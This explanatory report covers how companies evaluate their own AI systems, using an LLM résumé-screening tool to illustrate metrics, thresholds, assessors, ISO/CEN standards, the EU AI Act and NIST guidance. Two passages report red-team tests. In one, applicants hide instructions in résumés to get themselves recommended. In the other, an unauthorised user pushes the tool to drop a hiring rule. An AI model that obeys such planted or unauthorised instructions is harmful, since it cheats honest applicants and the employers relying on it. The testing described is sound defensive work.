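# Standard Metrics and Evaluation Frameworks for Companies Assessing Their Own AI Systems

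## The parts of an AI assessment: what is measured, how, against what limit, and by whom

An AI assessment is a structured check of an artificial intelligence (AI) system, or of the organisation responsible for it, that ends in a judgment. Companies carry out these assessments before they release or buy a product and while they use it. Some do so because the law requires it, others because customers or investors ask for evidence. *AI assessments*, a 2025 policy paper from the accounting firm EY and two accountancy bodies, notes that policy texts use "audit", "assurance", "certification" and "benchmark testing" almost interchangeably, and that "audit" sometimes covers investigative journalism.

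An AI assessment requires four choices: what property to measure, how to test it, what result counts as a pass, and who does the work. The property might be accuracy, for example. The evaluation protocol is the full test procedure, made up of the items, prompts, settings, tools, number of runs and scoring method. The threshold is the result that the system must reach, or must not exceed, to pass. EY divides an assessment into "what", "how" and "who", and places the pass criteria under "how". Treating the threshold separately is useful because two assessors can run the same test, get the same number and still disagree about whether the system passed.

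Suppose a company is about to release a hiring tool that reads job applications and recommends whom to shortlist. The tool is built on a large language model, a program that learns to read and write language from vast amounts of text, which the company buys from another firm. The company is usually called the provider of the tool, and the employers who will use it to screen applicants are called the deployers. Before release, the company wants to be able to tell those employers that the tool works.

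### The property

"Works" could mean that the tool is accurate, that it treats groups of applicants equally, that nobody can manipulate it, or that it gives consistent answers, and each of these needs its own test.

Accuracy here means favouring the better-qualified applicant. Past hiring records make a poor answer key because recruiters make mistakes and have biases. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) therefore creates its own. The researchers generated a résumé that met every required qualification in a real job description. They then made weaker versions by deleting one, two or three of those qualifications, and stronger versions by adding preferred ones. Their metric, the rule that turns observations into a number, was the share of pairs in which a model picked the stronger résumé. When the two résumés differed by one qualification,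 Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 87 to 93% of pairs and GPT-4o-mini in 50 to 59%. When they differed by three, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly in 99% and GPT-4o-mini in 86 to 97%. A refusal to choose counted as an error, and for eight of the nine models refusals made up at least 84% of the errors. The models date from 2025 or earlier, so current ones may well do better, but a company could run the same test on its own job descriptions.

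To test for unequal selection, the tester reverses this design, keeping the qualifications equal and changing only the signals of race or gender, such as the applicant's name. An even-handed model that has to choose should pick each group about half the time. In the same study, GPT-5 came close to that, but Claude Sonnet 4, the most accurate of the nine models, did not. The models tended to pick White men least often, the reverse of what several earlier studies had found. Castleman and colleagues conclude that a model can be "valid yet unfair", so a company cannot use a model's accuracy as evidence of equal treatment.

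Security is another problem, because applicants write the text that the tool processes and can hide a line in a résumé instructing it to recommend them. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026), in *Can AI Judge You?*, planted such instructions at the top, middle and end of résumés and counted how often four models followed them. Without protection, three of the four often did. Warning the model and marking the résumé text as untrusted sharply reduced the rate for two of those three but did not stop the third.

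To measure reliability, the tester changes something that should not affect the result and checks whether the result changes. Roy and colleagues showed four models each pair of résumés in both orders. All four favoured the second résumé, and two of them, Nemotron-3-Ultra and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, picked the stronger one less than half the time when it came first. Shuffling the order and reporting only the average accuracy would hide this.

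### The evaluation protocol

A company that reports on unequal selection still has to choose how to measure it, and that choice can reverse the conclusion. The clearest evidence comes from Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026). *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* analyzed about 4.2 million real applications that one vendor, pymetrics, had screened for 156 employers, and compared the share of applicants the software recommended in each racial group. In US practice, a group's selection rate is a warning sign when it is below 0.8 times the rate of the most selected group and the gap is statistically significant.

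With all applications pooled, the software recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of White applicants, a ratio of about 0.90, so the vendor passes. The researchers then ran the same calculation for each position separately. Of the 772 positions with enough data on Black applicants, 10.62% fell below the limit. In an explanation published by Stanford HAI, the researchers give the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs and rarely for finance jobs, two patterns that cancel out in the average.

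The new study reproduced the pooled result that researchers at pymetrics had published earlier, and neither analysis contained an arithmetical mistake. The argument for analyzing each position separately is that US guidelines call for checking for discrimination job by job, and that an applicant applies for a particular job. But a company may have official reasons to pool. Fortune (2026) reported the researchers' view that New York City's guidance for its hiring-tool law appears to have auditors combine data across positions and employers.

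The form of the answer also affects what a test finds. In one test by Roy and colleagues, the model MiniMax-M3 scored résumés for a software job out of 100. Its average score fell from 72.0 to 59.5 when the researchers removed three required qualifications. When they asked the same model for a yes or no instead, it shortlisted every version every time. A company's conclusion about whether missing qualifications affect the model's answers would therefore depend on which form it tested.

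### The threshold

For unequal selection, the company at least has a numerical limit to use, the 0.8 from US federal guidelines of 1978. *Applied and Filtered* (Galdón-Clavell, 2026), an audit of a public employment agency in Barcelona, used it as a working benchmark but noted that neither EU nor Spanish law contains an equivalent figure.

The other properties have no comparable numerical limit. Castleman and colleagues flagged accuracy scores below 0.95, but they chose that threshold themselves. Whether 93% accuracy on closely matched résumés is good enough depends on the use. A 7% error rate affects many people if hundreds of applicants for one competitive post cluster near the cut, but it may affect few if a recruiter rereads every close case. Setting a limit for security is even harder, because an applicant who finds a sentence that works can share it, and a low average failure rate then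 gives little protection. Roy and colleagues leave the level of acceptable risk to further research. The company would therefore have to set the limit itself, perhaps after seeing its own results.

### Who does the work

The terms for this choice come from conformity assessment, the long-established practice of showing that a product or organisation meets stated requirements. BSI, the British standards body, says a first, second or third party can do this work. The first party supplies what is being assessed, the second has a user's interest in it, as a buyer does, and the third is independent of both. Open Textbooks for Hong Kong gives the example of a third-party laboratory that tests a toy for heavy metals and belongs to neither the toy's maker nor its buyer.

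The hiring-tool company makes a first-party assessment, or self-assessment, when it tests its own product. An employer that tries out the tool before signing a contract makes a second-party assessment. An outside body with no stake in the result makes a third-party assessment, also called an independent audit. The company is the first party for its tool and a second party for the language model it buys. An employer that later reviews its own use of the tool is making a first-party assessment.

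EY, which sells assessments, suggests that readers may find third-party work more credible, especially where the assessor follows professional rules on ethics and reporting. But outsiders cannot always see a company's own test data. Job applicants are suing Workday, a large maker of personnel software, over alleged discrimination by its screening tools, and they asked for the company's bias-testing data. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing And Applicant Data* that a judge refused the request in May 2026 because Workday's lawyers had curated the data and attorney-client privilege protected it. The applicants therefore cannot check how thorough the tests were. Outsiders can also depend on the company they examine. The pymetrics researchers worked with data from the vendor, though their agreement gave it no power to edit or veto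 their findings.

### Governance, conformity and performance

Assessments also differ in their object. The accountancy body ACCA, which produced the policy paper with EY, sorts them into three kinds:

- A governance assessment looks at whether an organisation has suitable policies, processes and people to manage an AI system.
- A conformity assessment looks at whether the system complies with a law, regulation, standard or other requirement.
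- A performance assessment measures how well the system does its job, including its accuracy, reliability and freedom from discrimination.

The hiring-tool company could pass one kind of assessment and fail another. It might have a risk committee, trained staff and complete records, but sell a tool that picks the stronger of two similar résumés only half the time. A small start-up might have an excellent tool but none of the paperwork that a regulator requires. EY points out that the kinds also overlap. For example, checking how a company manages AI against a published standard is both a governance and a conformity assessment.

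Certifying a company's AI governance does not establish how its AI performs, as Workday's case shows. In June 2025 Workday (2025) announced that outside assessors had certified its AI governance programme against ISO 42001, an international management standard, and had attested that the programme matched a risk framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). A year later a federal judge let most of the job applicants' discrimination claims against the company go forward. Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, quotes the company's denial and its statement that it rigorously tests its products. The court has not found that the tools discriminate, so the case does not show that a performance assessment failed. But the governance certificate does not resolve the applicants' complaint, because the assessors examined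 how Workday manages AI and the complaint concerns whom its software rejects.

### The model and the system

A model is the trained component, and a system is the product built around it, including its instructions, data, tools and filters. The hiring-tool company sells a system built on a model it buys. If it passes on test results for the model, those results won't cover anything the company added. They can still help it choose a supplier. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026), for example, tested each model on 24,024 matched pairs of résumés and compared the share of yes answers for Black and White applicants.

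Those additions can change the result a great deal. Roy and colleagues kept their four models fixed and varied the surrounding controls. In one test, a user with no authority to change the hiring rule asked the tool to drop a mandatory qualification and shortlist a particular candidate. The models complied 65% of the time when they were given only the hiring rule. Compliance fell to 6% when the researchers added instructions about who may change the rules, and to about 1% when they also marked off the user's request from the rest of the text. Testing the models alone could not have predicted which of these rates a customer would get.

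The appropriate cut-off score also depends on the model. The same researchers found that the score out of 100 that best matched each model's own shortlisting decisions was 53 for MiniMax-M3 and 73 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. A candidate with 60 points would therefore pass with MiniMax-M3 but not with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. If the supplier swaps in a new version, an employer's old cut-off may no longer mean the same thing, so the employer has to test the tool again.

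An assessment can also cover how the deployer uses the system. At the Barcelona agency, staff chose search terms, a vendor's platform returned profiles, and staff then picked the shortlist. Galdón-Clavell, of the audit firm Eticas, followed about 497,000 pairings of candidates and vacancies through this process. Men and women did equally well overall, but in mid-salary jobs the shortlisting ratio for women was 0.786. The agency could not see the platform's matching logic or any fairness tests by the vendor, so it could not tell how much the software contributed to the gap. The records also lacked candidates' skills and experience, so it is unclear how much of the gap reflects differences in qualifications. Even so, a test of the platform alone would have left out how staff chose the search terms and the shortlist.

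### Laws, standards, guidance and benchmarks

A company that does not want to make all four choices alone can look for a document that specifies some of them. These documents differ in who writes them and in what happens to a company that ignores them.

| Document | Who writes it | Force | Example for a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law | A legislature | Binding on those it covers | The EU's AI Act |
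| Formal standard | A standards organisation, through expert committees | Voluntary, unless a law or contract gives it effect | ISO 42001 |
| Official guidance | A government agency | Usually advisory, though companies have good reason to follow their regulator | The US guidelines with the 0.8 limit |
| Industry benchmark | Researchers, companies or trade groups | None in law; its weight comes from common use | A fixed set of résumé pairs that many vendors run |

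People often use these labels loosely. *A Five-Layer Framework for AI Governance* (Agarwal and Nene, 2025) lists NIST's risk framework among the standards, although NIST, a government agency, wrote it as voluntary guidance. Workday's announcement called both of its results "certifications". The difference matters to buyers because a company can claim to follow guidance that contains no test it could fail.

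Legally binding requirements can also lack detail. The EU's AI Act classes hiring tools as high-risk, and Galdón-Clavell reports that the resulting duties apply from 2 December 2027, after a postponement. Agarwal and Nene observe that the Act requires providers to evaluate these systems for bias but gives them no detailed procedure or benchmark. They add that software for calculating fairness metrics is plentiful and free, while several of the procedures for using it are still in draft. Castleman and colleagues write that without minimum standards or open test data, buyers have no meaningful way to judge whether a hiring tool is reliable. The company in the example can therefore learn from the law that it must examine bias, but not which résumés to use, how to group the results or what ratio is good enough.

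## International and European standards for AI testing and quality

Standards committees are writing much of the detail that the AI Act leaves out. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) run a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, whose standards companies anywhere can use. Their European counterparts, CEN and CENELEC, run a joint committee, JTC 21, which mainly writes standards to support EU law. *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a status list from the Luxembourg government site Portail Qualité, lists 44 published SC 42 standards and another 48 in preparation as of July 2026. For JTC 21, it lists 18 published and 35 in preparation.

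Even so, these standards contain few requirements that the company's hiring tool could fail. The table sorts the main standards by the decision each one helps a company make. "EN" marks a finished European standard, "prEN" a draft, and "TS" a technical specification, which needs less agreement than a full standard. None of the published documents in the table sets a minimum score.

| Standard | Subject | Choice it helps to settle | Status in late 2026 |
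|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 | AI management system | None directly | Published 2023 |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | Impact assessment | The property | Published 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | Bodies that certify management systems | Who does the work | Published 2025 |
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Quality model | The property | Published 2023, under revision |
| ISO/IEC TS 4213 | Classification performance | The protocol (metrics) | Published 2022, successor in preparation |
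| ISO/IEC 24029 series | Robustness of neural networks | The protocol | First parts published |
| ISO/IEC 42119 series | Testing of AI | The protocol | In preparation as a series |
| EN 18286 | Quality management | None directly | Published and cited in 2026 |
| prEN 18228 | Risk management | The threshold, which the provider has to set | Draft |
| prEN 18229 series | Logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy | The property | Drafts |

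### Management systems and impact assessments

Outside assessors certified Workday against the management standard ISO/IEC 42001. To meet the standard, a company must adopt an AI policy, assign responsibilities, assess the risks and impacts of its systems, audit its own work and have senior managers review the results. It does not have to run any particular test of the product.

ISO/IEC 42006 applies to the firms that issue the certificates and covers matters such as their auditors' competence. It helps determine who may carry out the audits, but those audits examine the management system.

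ISO/IEC 42005 guides a company through an impact assessment, a written account of how an AI system could affect people and society. The assessment can help the company choose what to measure. For example, the company might realise that its system could disadvantage applicants who have an employment gap after an illness, and then test for this. The standard only gives guidance, so a company cannot pass or fail it.

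### Qualities and formulas

A quality model is an organised list of the qualities a good system has. ISO/IEC 25059 adapts ISO's general software quality model to AI, with qualities such as robustness, transparency and the ability of a person to intervene. A tester can use the standard as a checklist, but it does not provide the tests.

ISO/IEC TS 4213 is more concrete. It deals with classification, where a system sorts items into categories, and gives formulas for scoring the result. When a tool answers yes or no, each of its decisions falls into one of four groups. A true positive (TP) is a qualified applicant whom the tool shortlists, and a false positive (FP) is an unqualified applicant whom it shortlists. A true negative (TN) is an unqualified applicant whom it rejects, and a false negative (FN) is a qualified applicant whom it rejects. The specification's formulas include these:

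- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN), the share of all decisions that are right.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of shortlisted applicants who are qualified.
- Recall = TP / (TP + FN), the share of qualified applicants whom the tool shortlists.
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only if precision and recall are both high.

Suppose 1,000 people apply for jobs and 100 of them are qualified. A screening tool shortlists 120 people, including 80 of the qualified ones. Its accuracy is 94%, its precision 67%, its recall 80% and its F1 score 0.73. A tool that rejected everybody would still be 90% accurate, because 900 of the applicants are unqualified, but its recall would be zero.

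The specification also covers tests of statistical significance, which help a company check whether a difference between two systems might be due to chance. It does not specify which formula a company should use for hiring or what result is good enough. To use the formulas, the tester must already know who is qualified, which is often the hardest part with real applicants. SC 42 is preparing a full standard, ISO/IEC 4213, that adds regression (predicting a number), clustering (grouping similar items) and recommendation. A tool that ranks applicants probably fits best under recommendation.

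The ISO/IEC 24029 series deals with the robustness of neural networks, the type of program behind most current AI. One part covers formal methods, which testers use to try to prove that a network f gives the same answer for every input close to a given input x, meaning that f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ at a distance of at most ε from x. The tester chooses ε and how to measure distance. This works reasonably well for images, where a small distance can mean a slight change in some pixels. A small distance is much harder to define for a résumé, where changing one word, such as "has" to "lacks", can reverse the meaning. Such proofs are also very hard for networks as large as today's language models.

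Testers of language-based products depend heavily on standards that SC 42 was still developing in July 2026. The Luxembourg list of standards in preparation includes the 42119 series on AI testing, ISO/IEC 23282 on evaluating the accuracy of natural-language systems, and ISO/IEC 25590, which gives guidance on the quality of generative AI's output.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The choice of formula will also have legal consequences in the EU. Article 15 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an "appropriate" level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. Providers must declare their systems' accuracy levels, and the metrics used to measure them, in the instructions for use. The Act doesn't set a figure for "appropriate" or list the metrics to use. Article 15 directs the Commission to work with metrology bodies (specialists in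 measurement) and others to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

This gives the provider a lot of freedom in choosing which metrics to declare. In the example above, the company could truthfully declare an accuracy of 94% and a competitor a recall of 80%. An employer comparing the two sets of instructions couldn't tell which tool was better, and the two figures could even describe the same tool.

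Article 9 of the Act requires providers to test high-risk systems against metrics and thresholds that they have defined beforehand and that suit the system's purpose. A company therefore may not choose a threshold after seeing the test results, though it can still set one in advance that is easy to meet.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act, restates a rule from the Cyber Resilience Act, an EU law on the security of products with digital elements. Under this rule, an AI system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act counts as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the company's declaration of conformity covers those requirements.

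### How a European standard is made

For the rest of Article 15, the EU is relying on harmonised standards to supply the missing methods. The European Commission explains on its page of questions and answers how such a standard comes about. With the usual CEN and CENELEC voting procedure added, the route has six steps:

1. The Commission sends the standards bodies a request that lists the subjects and the legal requirements to cover. For the AI Act there are ten subjects, including risk management, data quality, accuracy, robustness and quality management.
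2. Experts draft the text in JTC 21, which they join through their national standards bodies. Commission officials attend the meetings as advisers and observers but do not write the text.
3. The draft goes out for enquiry. National bodies publish it and collect comments from anyone who is interested.
4. National bodies vote on the final text.
5. CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and their members must adopt it as a national standard without changing it.
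6. The Commission checks the standard against the Act. If it is satisfied, it publishes the reference in the EU's Official Journal.

EN 18286, on quality management, is the first AI Act standard to complete the process from drafting to citation in the Official Journal. Its enquiry draft dates from October 2025. CEN-CENELEC's catalogue entry, *Artificial intelligence* (2026), dates the close of the approval stage to 11 June 2026. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced its publication at the end of July. Digital Policy Alert, a database of technology regulation, records that the Commission cited the standard in the Official Journal on 14 October 2026, through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274. The citation came about three years and five months after the Commission's first request.

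A company that follows a cited standard benefits from a "presumption of conformity", which means the authorities have to show that it breaks the law. Without the presumption, the company would have to show that it complies. An authority can still disprove the presumption, so the Commission slightly overstated its effect when it wrote, in a reply that the European Ombudsman published, that manufacturers who rely on cited standards are "automatically deemed compliant". Following the standard is voluntary, and a company may show compliance another way.

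The presumption of conformity covers only the legal requirements that the standard addresses, which are listed in an annex to each harmonised standard. EN 18286 addresses the duty to have a quality management system. Following it does not give a hiring-tool company a presumption that its tool meets the accuracy requirement in Article 15.

An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not give a company this legal benefit either. The European Commission prefers to build on international standards where it can, but it requested a new standard because it found that the goals and definitions of 42001 do not match the quality management system in the Act. A company that already has a 42001 system does not need to start again, since the draft of EN 18286 includes a table showing how the two standards correspond.

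The Commission has not yet requested any standards for general-purpose AI models, such as the one inside the hiring tool, according to *AI Act*, a European Parliament research service briefing updated in October 2026. Makers of these models can use a voluntary code of practice instead, but the code gives no presumption of conformity.

### What the European drafts contain

EN 18286 covers how a provider manages its work on an AI system from design to retirement. CEN-CENELEC's October 2025 draft has clauses on a strategy for complying with the law, verification and validation, data, suppliers, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. The clauses on suppliers and on changes to a system should matter to a company that buys its language model, because the supplier may replace the model at any time. Quality has an unusual meaning in the draft, where it can be understood as compliance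 with all the AI Act requirements that apply to providers. An employer assessing a hiring tool would more likely mean that the tool picks good applicants.

The draft on risk management, prEN 18228, comes closer to the question of what result is good enough. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) builds on product-safety practice and defines risk by two components, the probability of a harm and its severity. It concerns risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights, and explicitly excludes risks to the company itself. The provider works through these steps:

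- It sets criteria for which risks are acceptable.
- It describes the system's intended purpose and the misuse that it can reasonably foresee.
- It identifies hazards and estimates the probability and severity of the harm they could cause.
- It compares the results with its criteria, reduces the risks that are too high and checks that the measures work.
- It judges whether the remaining risk, taken as a whole, is acceptable, and keeps collecting information after the sale.

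For the hiring tool, one hazard is that the model reacts to names, and the harm is that qualified people lose a chance at a job because of their origin. The company would estimate how often this happens, perhaps with matched résumés, and compare the result with its own threshold for acceptable risk. The draft requires providers to set this threshold objectively but "does not specify acceptable risk levels", so the company must choose a limit and justify it.

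Some constraints apply to the limit a company picks. Providers must take into account the generally acknowledged state of the art, and the draft has annexes on the evidence for a criterion and on interference with fundamental rights. An assessor could use these to challenge a company whose limit is far looser than its competitors'. But the assessor would first need to know what competitors achieve, and there is no agreed way to measure that yet.

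The division of the prEN 18229 drafts on trustworthiness into parts has changed several times. CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), a draft of part 1 from May 2026, covers only logging, the automatic recording of what a system does. The risk management draft from the same month still describes part 1 as covering logging, transparency and human oversight. By July, the Luxembourg list had transparency as part 2 and human oversight as part 3.

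Accuracy has also moved, from a part 2 that it shared with robustness to a project of its own. The Serbian standards institute, ISS, lists the earlier part 2, on which comments closed on 6 January 2026. *AI trustworthiness framework*, an entry in the project list of the German standards body DIN, gives 4 August 2026 as the start of "Part 4: Accuracy". The drafters can presumably reuse some of the earlier text, but accuracy was still among the least advanced subjects in late 2026, although it is the one on which Article 15 most needs a method.

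The Luxembourg list also includes drafts on more specific topics: prEN 18283 on bias, prEN 18284 on datasets, prEN 18282 on cybersecurity, prEN 18281 on evaluating the accuracy of computer vision, and prEN 18285 on conformity assessment. JTC 21 is also preparing an overview of how all these documents fit together.

### Why the standards are late

The Commission made its first request in May 2023 and set a deadline of April 2025, which JTC 21 missed. The Commission updated the request in June 2025 and extended the deadline to August 2025, but JTC 21 missed that deadline too.

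Part of the reason is that the work began before the law was finished. According to the European Commission's later request, the first request addressed the subjects of the proposed AI Act, whose final text appeared only in July 2024. The JRC, the Commission's in-house research service, also found shortly after the Act's adoption that the committee's experts often struggled to agree on which new standards to write and what each should cover. This is understandable, since they had to agree on requirements for hiring software, medical devices and exam scoring at once.

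In October 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC decided to speed up work on the key standards, aiming to have them available by the end of 2026. According to CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards*, they asked JTC 21 to form a small group of experts already active in the work. The group would finish six of the most delayed drafts, then pass them to the regular working groups for final comments. The boards also decided that if a standard's enquiry has a positive outcome, it will skip the formal vote and JTC 21 will deal with the enquiry comments in the next version.

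This saves time but disadvantages outsiders. For instance, if a civil-society group finds a serious flaw during the enquiry but enough national bodies approve the draft anyway, JTC 21 can publish it with the flaw and start correcting it afterwards. Companies could rely on the flawed version in the meantime if the Commission cites it. The Commission's review is a safeguard, but the Commission checks whether the text matches the Act, which is a narrower question than whether a test method is good. CEN-CENELEC calls the measures exceptional and temporary and points out that the enquiry stays open to everyone.

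There is also a dispute over who can follow the drafting. The European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration in EU institutions, took up a complaint about transparency in AI standard-setting with the Commission. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the Commission was asked to ensure the process becomes more open. Cost can be another obstacle, as DIN's *AI Risk Management* (2026) lists the German and English draft of prEN 18228 at 173.40 euros and up.

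The speed-up has not met its target for most of the standards. According to European Parliament Research, EN 18286 was the only one in the Official Journal in October 2026, and the others were still in development. The German enquiry on the risk management draft ran until 11 November, so that standard is very unlikely to be ready by the end of the year.

### The postponement of the high-risk duties

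The duties for high-risk systems such as hiring tools were due to apply from 2 August 2026. By late 2025 it was clear that companies would not have the standards by then, and the Commission proposed to change the dates. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025) describes the original proposal, under which the duties would apply only once the standards and other support tools were in place.

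The final law, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, sets fixed dates instead. The duties apply from 2 December 2027 to uses the AI Act lists as high-risk, including hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices. This delays the duties for hiring tools by 16 months. The EU adopted the law on 8 July 2026, and it entered into force on 27 July, six days before the original start date.

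Fixed dates give companies certainty. They also remove an incentive for companies that send experts to JTC 21 to slow down the drafting, which under the original idea could have delayed their own legal duties. The disadvantage is that the duties now take effect even if the standards aren't ready.

Late standards were only one reason for the delay. The recitals of the European Union regulation, which explain its purpose, also list late guidance and the slow creation of national authorities and conformity assessment arrangements. It is hard to say how much each contributed, and finishing the standards alone might not have been enough to keep the 2026 date.

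The new date of December 2027 may still leave too little time to finish the standards. EN 18286 took about a year to go from enquiry draft to citation. At that pace, the risk management standard, whose draft dates from May 2026, would be cited around the middle of 2027. The accuracy project began in August 2026, 16 months before the duties apply to hiring tools. If enquiry, approval and citation again take a year, that leaves about four months for drafting. A company that has to declare accuracy levels in December 2027 may therefore have to choose its own method.

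Many tools will also be exempt from the duties for longer. Under the regulation's grace period, a type of system that is lawfully on the market before the relevant date can stay there without new obligations as long as its design does not change significantly. A hiring tool launched in November 2027 would be covered by the grace period, but the same tool launched in January 2028 would not. The effect of this rule depends on what counts as a significant change. Replacing the language model might well count, but a series of small updates can also change how a hiring tool behaves.

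### Process standards and the quality of the product

The standards that have progressed furthest in both committees are about process. The main argument for them is that they remain useful as technology changes. Requirements to define tests in advance, keep records and retest after a change make as much sense for a language model as for the simpler software of ten years ago. Measurement standards become outdated sooner. SC 42 is already replacing ISO/IEC TS 4213, published in 2022, with a standard for more kinds of task. Neither title covers the free text that many products now produce.

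Numeric thresholds in a standard go out of date even faster than formulas. The best cut-off score for shortlisting differed widely between models in tests by Roy and colleagues, so a fixed cut-off could be wrong as soon as a vendor changed its model. Process standards can also apply to many sectors at once. An error rate that is tolerable in a hiring tool may be far too high in a medical device, so it would be difficult to set one pass mark for both.

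Process standards have some support from the people they should protect. ANEC, which represents consumers in European standardisation, took part in the work on EN 18286. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) presents the standard as a way to turn legal requirements into practical processes that others can verify, resulting in stronger safeguards for consumers. An outsider can check whether a company retested its tool after changing the model, which is a real improvement on having no record.

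The objection is that a company can follow the process and still ship a poor product. Suppose the hiring-tool company decides in advance that a selection ratio of 0.75 is acceptable and writes down its reasons. It tests all applications together, gets a ratio of 0.90 and files the report. Its records are complete, its managers have reviewed them and its complaint procedures are in order. Yet the tool might fall below 0.75 for many individual positions, just as pymetrics had positions below 0.8 that did not show in its pooled figures. An auditor of the management system might notice that the test is weak, but the standard contains no number or method the auditor could use to overrule the company. There might be no outside auditor anyway, since makers of hiring tools may declare their own conformity.

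Defenders of process standards can reply that a company that records its choices exposes them to criticism, which is true if someone outside the company can read the records. Job applicants normally can't, so this is less reassuring for them.

The two arguments are largely compatible because they concern different choices. Changing technology is a reason not to write a fixed pass mark into a general standard, but a much weaker reason not to fix how companies calculate and report a result. A standard could require hiring-tool vendors to report selection ratios for each position and for all positions together, and leave the acceptable ratio to the law or the buyer. That requirement would still apply if a vendor changed its model, and it would let an employer compare two vendors. The draft on bias, prEN 18283, is the most likely place for such a rule in Europe, since its title includes "concepts,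 measures and requirements". ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 13* (2026) includes a table of the standards that companies may use to show compliance with each requirement of the Act. However, until JTC 21 finishes the drafts and the Commission cites them, a hiring-tool company can get the legal presumption only for its quality management.

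## Government guidance and free testing tools

A company that has to test its product before those standards are ready can use free government guidance and software. None of it is binding. Most of it deals with the evaluation protocol, which the published standards cover in little detail.

### The "measure" function of NIST's framework

The broadest of these documents is the AI Risk Management Framework, which NIST published in 2023 and which Workday's assessors used. It divides the work into four functions: "govern" (policies and responsibilities), "map" (the system's purpose, setting and risks), "measure" (testing) and "manage" (acting on the results). Under the measure function, a company does four things:

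- It chooses methods and metrics for the risks it has mapped, beginning with the most serious, and records any risk that it cannot or will not measure.
- It evaluates the system for a list of qualities, including safety, security, privacy and fairness, and documents the results.
- It keeps track of risks after release, including those that are hard to measure.
- It collects feedback from users and specialists on whether its measurements work.

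The framework also recommends including assessors who were not front-line developers of the system. It treats being "valid and reliable" as the basis for all the other qualities. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) quotes the framework's definition of reliability as the ability to perform as required, without failure, for a given time and under given conditions. But the framework contains no test for reliability and does not prescribe how much risk is tolerable. The hiring-tool company would learn that it should evaluate fairness and write down the result, but would have to find a method elsewhere.

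NIST has started to supply methods for test, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) of AI. *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026) introduces a draft framework for designing a customised assessment in four stages. A company starts from its own objectives, then assembles a set of tests, called "events", and tools that produce data on the concepts it cares about. The draft is general because it covers every kind of AI. NIST has a more specific draft, AI 800-2, for products built on language models.

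### Two documents, one procedure

NIST announced the draft of AI 800-2 in January 2026 in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. The draft covers one type of test, in which software runs a model through a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) and grades the answers. NIST wrote it for technical staff at developers, deployers and outside evaluators.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed its own guidance on the same type of test. The Network consists of government bodies from ten members, including the US, the UK, the EU, Japan and Singapore. Its *Best Practice* is written for third-party evaluators, but a company can follow the same steps with its own product. The two documents agree on most points, but this is only weak evidence that the advice is right, because the Network built its document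 on NIST's draft. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that NIST's AI centre, CAISI, founded the Network.

AI 800-2 still appears to be a draft. The comment period closed on 31 March 2026, the Network's July document cites the initial public draft, and NIST's updates through early December include no final version.

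Together the documents describe eight steps, each of which leaves a record.

| Step | What the company writes down |
|---|---|
| State the objective | Why it is testing, such as to choose between two models |
| Define the property | An exact definition, what the definition leaves out, and any component skills that need separate tests |
| Choose a benchmark | What the benchmark measures, how that relates to the objective, and its difficulty, quality and known flaws |
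| Design the protocol | Items, prompt format, settings, number of attempts, scoring rule and way of combining attempts |
| Elicit performance | The division of the test items, every setting tried, and the reasons for the final choice |
| Run | Model version, host, code version, full logs of answers and grading, and the purpose of each run |
| Debug | Faults, fixes and any parts of the test that it ran again |
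| Report | Each test separately, with its uncertainty and the limits of the claim |

### From objective to benchmark

The early steps concern construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is said to measure. In the Network's hiring example, a company may prioritize either recall or precision, depending on its business aims. If the company records this choice beforehand, it cannot quietly switch to whichever formula gives the better figure. The Network also regards preregistration as best practice, in which evaluators agree on the experiments and review a draft of the report before they start work with the model. Preregistration resembles the AI Act's rule that providers define metrics and thresholds in advance, but involves no threshold.

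A company choosing a benchmark should establish whether the benchmark measures the property of interest directly, measures something related, or predicts a later outcome. A set of matched résumés directly measures whether a model notices a missing qualification, but a company would need further evidence to claim that the people on the shortlist would do the job well. If every leading model scores 99% on a benchmark, the benchmark is too easy to help the company choose between them.

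Another danger is contamination, where a model has seen the test items in training and so scores higher than it would on new ones. The hiring-tool company buys its model and probably cannot inspect the training data, so unpublished test items are safer. However, outsiders cannot repeat the test unless the company shares those items.

### The protocol and the way attempts are combined

The Network separates how a model produces answers from how the tester grades them. Grading should be the same for every model in a comparison, but the prompts may differ depending on the objective. If the company wants to know which model works best with its existing instructions, it should give every model those instructions. If it wants to know what each model could do in a redesigned product, it should write a suitable prompt for each, because a prompt that suits one model may make another look worse than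 it is.

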